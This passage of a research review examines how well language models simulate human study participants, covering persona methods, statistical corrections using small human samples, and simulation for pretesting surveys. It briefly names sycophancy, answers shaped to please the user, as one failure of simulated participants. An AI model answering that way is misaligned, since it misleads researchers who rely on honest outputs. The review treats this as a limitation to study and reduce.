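If two groups of people rated the same products and their averages correlated at 0.80, a simulation that correlated with people at 0.72 would reach 90% of that level. This percentage measures how well the simulation ranks products by their average appeal. It doesn't mean that nine out of ten answers were right, or that the model could predict what a particular customer thinks.

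The realistic spread of ratings is a separate result, and probably more useful to survey researchers. But people were rating how likely they were to buy, and many who say they will buy a product never do. Even a simulation that matched these ratings perfectly would predict purchases no better than the ratings do. The surveys also covered only one product category, and the researcher's choice of reference sentences can change the ratings.

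### SPIN and the limits of a better persona

Adding facts about a person to the prompt does little by itself to improve predictions of that person's behaviour. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations for both base and tuned models. However, the prompts already contained the person's earlier choices, so the personal facts may have added little new information.

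Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of the persona in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*. Their system, SPIN, divides the work among separate calls to the same model:

1. The model reads the description of the person, without seeing the experiment, and scores five traits, such as fairness sensitivity and aversion to uncertainty. It also writes rules for how the person tends to react to certain cues.
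2. It reads these scores and rules together with the situation, and estimates the person's state of mind on six scales, such as trust and inner conflict.
3. It reads only the state of mind and the question, and answers.

The first result is stored and reused, so the same person enters every condition with the same personality.

Deng and colleagues tested SPIN on two sets of classic studies. In one, people made choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with or without knowing the other player's choice. The other examined students who were privately uneasy about drinking on campus but believed their fellow students were not. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the simulated averages, choice rates and differences are to the human ones.

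| Model | No persona | Demographic facts | Life story | Better persona with free reasoning | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.821 |

SPIN scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher than using demographic facts and 0.04 to 0.19 higher than using a life story. The extra stages alone don't explain these gains, because the average score fell for all four models when the researchers kept the stages but let the model write free notes instead of using the fixed scales.

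The score is lenient, though. If 40% of people cooperate and 60% of simulated participants do, that item still scores 0.8, and a prompt with no persona scores about 0.7 overall. The gains were mainly in the averages and the differences between conditions. For three of the four models, at least one simpler prompt did better than SPIN on the part of the score that measures the spread of answers.

SPIN's prompts never contained the human results, but Deng and colleagues didn't test it on a held-out set of studies. The traits and states they chose, including sensitivity to norms and the fear of being exploited, suit these two sets of studies unusually well. Both sets come from HumanStudy-Bench, which has ten more. Richer personas raised some scores on that benchmark and lowered others, so SPIN could also fail on studies that its scales don't fit.

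## Checking simulated answers against human data

Better prompts and training on human answers can bring a model's answers closer to people's on average, but researchers still don't know how close they are on a new question. To address this, researchers in many published studies show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it, or suggest that others use it, on related questions without collecting human answers. Hullman and colleagues argue that this procedure can't support firm conclusions about human behaviour, however well the model has matched known results.

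### Why a good record isn't enough

Two conditions, based on an econometric analysis by Ludwig and colleagues, would have to hold before a model's answers could simply replace people's.

If a model's training data contained the scenarios being tested, memory may have raised its score. Researchers can seldom rule this out, because the companies behind the largest models don't publish their training data. They can instead list every scenario of interest in advance, such as all combinations of stakes and player numbers in a bargaining game, and collect human answers for a random selection. The model's accuracy on that selection is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate doesn't extend to scenarios outside the list.

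The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity under study. Suppose Democrats would give a charity $10.50 on average and Republicans $10.00, and a model overestimates the Democrats' figure by 50 cents and underestimates the Republicans' by the same amount. Each estimate is only about 5% off, and the overall average is exactly right if the parties have equal numbers, but the estimated difference between the parties is $1.50, three times the real one. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis that treated its labels as human ones was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

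A high correlation on past studies doesn't test this second condition. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.85 on past survey experiments. Even after the best possible linear rescaling, that leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.85²), or about half the standard deviation of the effects. Part of that error is noise in the human results, but the correlation doesn't show which new study the model will get badly wrong. To be sure the condition holds in a new study, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

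Checking simulated answers against human data matters most in confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses derived from theory. Readers expect a 95% confidence interval to contain the truth about 95% of the time, and an uncorrected simulation can't guarantee that. Checking matters less in exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses worth testing, because a false lead there leads to a wasted follow-up study that will usually expose the mistake.

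### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the best case for simulating human participants despite the known failures. They group these failures into five types: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, sycophancy (answers designed to please the user), "alienness" (human-looking answers that come from non-human processes) and poor performance in new settings. They think researchers can make progress on all five. Most studies have tried only a few of the available methods, so weak results so far are poor evidence of how well simulation could work.

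Some of the failures also come from training models to be assistants, and researchers might be able to partly undo the effects of that training. For example, developers try to reduce stereotyping, so a model that simulates corporate executives may make half of them women, although 90% of executives at the largest American companies were men in 2024. To reduce sycophancy, Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict the result as an expert would, instead of playing the participant. They suggest less for the last two problems, relying largely on better theory and more capable models.

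Both teams accept simulation for pilots and exploratory work, and want more checks against human data. They disagree about whether simulations with a good enough record could ever replace human data in a new study. Anthis and colleagues think researchers can trust simulations more in any field where simulations have repeatedly succeeded, and may eventually run complete studies on them. These could include studies that nobody could run on people, such as a test of a large-scale government policy, with human experiments to check parts of the simulation. Hullman and colleagues reply that a closer resemblance to people is useful but never enough by itself to make an inference valid.

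Hullman and colleagues are right that a record of accuracy is no guarantee, though this matters less if the model is very accurate. If a model's error for every group were under 10 cents, the difference between two groups could be off by at most 20 cents, which hardly matters when the real difference is $5. But many effects in the social sciences are small. Only human data can establish that a model's errors are smaller still, and no such data exist for a policy that nobody has tried.

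Anthis and colleagues propose that researchers build a record of how accurate simulations are by publishing their simulated predictions, ideally with human experts' forecasts, before collecting any human data. The model could not then have memorised the results, and it would be harder for researchers to report only the successes. Anthis and colleagues had not seen anyone do this when they wrote.

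### Correcting the model with a small human sample

A researcher who collects some human answers can use them to correct the model's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and Broska, Howes and van Loon applied it to simulated participants in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025). Mozer points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) that the method's formula for estimating an average is the same as one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s.

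Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the public supports a policy.

1. The model predicts the answers of a very large number of people from their descriptions. It puts support at 70%.
2. The researcher asks 200 real people from the same population, and 58% support the policy.
3. The model predicts the answers of those same 200 people without seeing what they said. It puts their support at 69%.
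4. The average gap between people and model is 58 − 69, or −11 points. Adding it to the model's overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

The model is about 11 points too high in both sets, so that error cancels out. What remains is the model's expectation that these 200 people are slightly less favourable than the population, by one point. The correction therefore moves the human figure up by a point, which is easier to see when the same sum is written as

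corrected estimate = 58% + λ (70% − 69%).

The weight λ is 1 in the example. If the model is bad at distinguishing supporters from opponents, the one-point difference contains little information, and a smaller weight gives a more precise result. A weight of 0 leaves the model's answers out of the estimate. Researchers estimate the best weight from the data.

How much human effort this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for those same people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with the best weight and far more simulated cases than human ones, n people give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without the model. The last column of the table shows the result when the weight is always 1, assuming that the model's answers vary as much as people's.

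| Correlation ρ | 200 people are worth, best weight | 200 people are worth, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.35 | 228 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 500 |

If the model is weak and the weight is fixed at 1, the researcher would do better without the simulation. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 for digital twins. Even with the best weight, a correlation that low adds the equivalent of only eight people, which would reduce the margin of error in the example from 6.8 points to 6.7. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to 4.1. The 0.85 from past experiments measures how well a model predicts the effects of whole treatments, not individuals' answers, so it shouldn't be used in this formula.

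In practice, the gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another team, working with 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys, gained up to 14%. In her blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman attributes such results partly to noise in people's answers in psychology studies, which she says is too great for any model to predict them well. She expects larger gains when models label texts, a task on which human coders mostly agree.

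Simulated answers are so cheap that even a small gain in precision may justify using them. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work through an experiment with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Their software recommends spending 97% of the budget on 970 people and adding 7,500 simulated cases, which would be about as precise as using 1,900 people and no simulated answers. However, the example uses invented predictions that correlate with people's answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77, far above the levels in the real applications.

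The method doesn't require an accurate model, but the human and simulated cases must come from the same population, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to match. If the 200 people are students and the simulated cases represent all adults, the gap measured among the students may differ from the gap among all adults. The same model and prompt must produce both sets of predictions, and the model must not have been trained on the human answers in the sample. In an experiment, the researcher must also assign people to conditions at random. The researcher should measure the gap separately in each condition, because a model that overstates a treatment's effect has a different error in each.

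Even then, the correction removes bias only on average over many samples, and an estimate of the gap between simulated and human answers can be off by several points when the human sample is small. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's bias reliably might already have enough for the study. The correction is most useful where extra precision is valuable and recruiting people is expensive, as in trials of health measures. It is least useful for hard-to-reach groups, because a gap measured on the general public may not hold for them.

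### Simulating first, then asking people

A researcher can avoid most of these requirements by using the model only to plan a study and drawing all conclusions from people. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". The researcher might simulate 50 versions of an experiment and run the best two with human participants. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Luke Hewitt, who worked on the GPT-4 forecasts, says he would simulate any new study on changing attitudes to climate or increasing trust in vaccines before running it.

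This kind of screening is least reliable for small effects, because a slight bias in the model can easily exceed them. That is a serious limitation, since most candidate ideas have a small effect or none. In four experiments by Manning and colleagues, simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects correctly, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Filtering by statistical significance doesn't help, since the models that Cui and colleagues tested found significant effects about as often when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. Ranking the versions is safer, though the order of closely ranked versions may mean nothing. The researcher should also choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, because Cummins showed that such choices can change the results substantially.

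Hullman suggests using models to test a study's design rather than to predict its result. A model can generate datasets with a smaller effect than the researcher hopes for, or with odd but plausible patterns, so the researcher can check whether the planned analysis would still work. This can be useful even if the model doesn't behave like people.

Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, apply similar thinking to the wording of questions. Their system writes biographies for 50 personas without reference to the study, then has an open model answer the draft questionnaire as each persona. A second model reads the reasoning that came before each answer and looks for questions that personas understood differently. The system does not check how closely the answers match people's. One draft question asked how often people had encountered online content made with AI. A persona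 who knew little about AI answered "not sure", and one who knew a lot answered "often". Each was judging their own ability to recognise such content, so the question mixed exposure with skill at detection.

The team tested the system on a 112-question survey from one of its own members' projects. For comparison, they paid six people to take the survey and criticise it, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise the design without simulation. Four team members rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The average was 2.44 for the system, 2.31 for Claude without simulation and 1.53 for the six people. The first two scores don't differ significantly, but the system found 49 serious problems that Claude missed without simulation, and overlooked 11 that Claude caught.

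The comparison doesn't show how much simulation itself helped, because the system used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write its criticisms. The human pilot was also a weak baseline, since only two of the six people offered any criticism. Trained interviewers who asked participants to think aloud would probably have learned more.

Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. In a survey of Ethiopian women's access to digital finance, it flagged that women who had said they owned no phone were later asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, so they could only answer "no". The researcher's team had recently found and fixed similar problems during fieldwork, and simulating the survey earlier might have caught them before then. The system also flagged that questions about borrowing a husband's phone made no sense for widows and women who had never married. For a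 study of returns at a grocery store, it suggested asking how customers had paid for the item, a question the researcher was surprised to have left out.

The system was less reliable at judging which problems mattered. The researchers lowered its severity ratings four times as often as they raised them, and some criticisms missed the purpose of a question, such as a deliberately silly one meant to keep people going through a long survey. The system also split grids of questions into separate items, so it could not detect when one change to the scale would fix a whole grid. One researcher said that its Indian personas resembled people from the 1980s, and the researcher working in Ethiopia found assumptions that did not hold there. The system suggested that she ask women for their household's main source of income. She liked the idea but knew that respondents might never answer truthfully,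 so she told the system to ask more indirectly.
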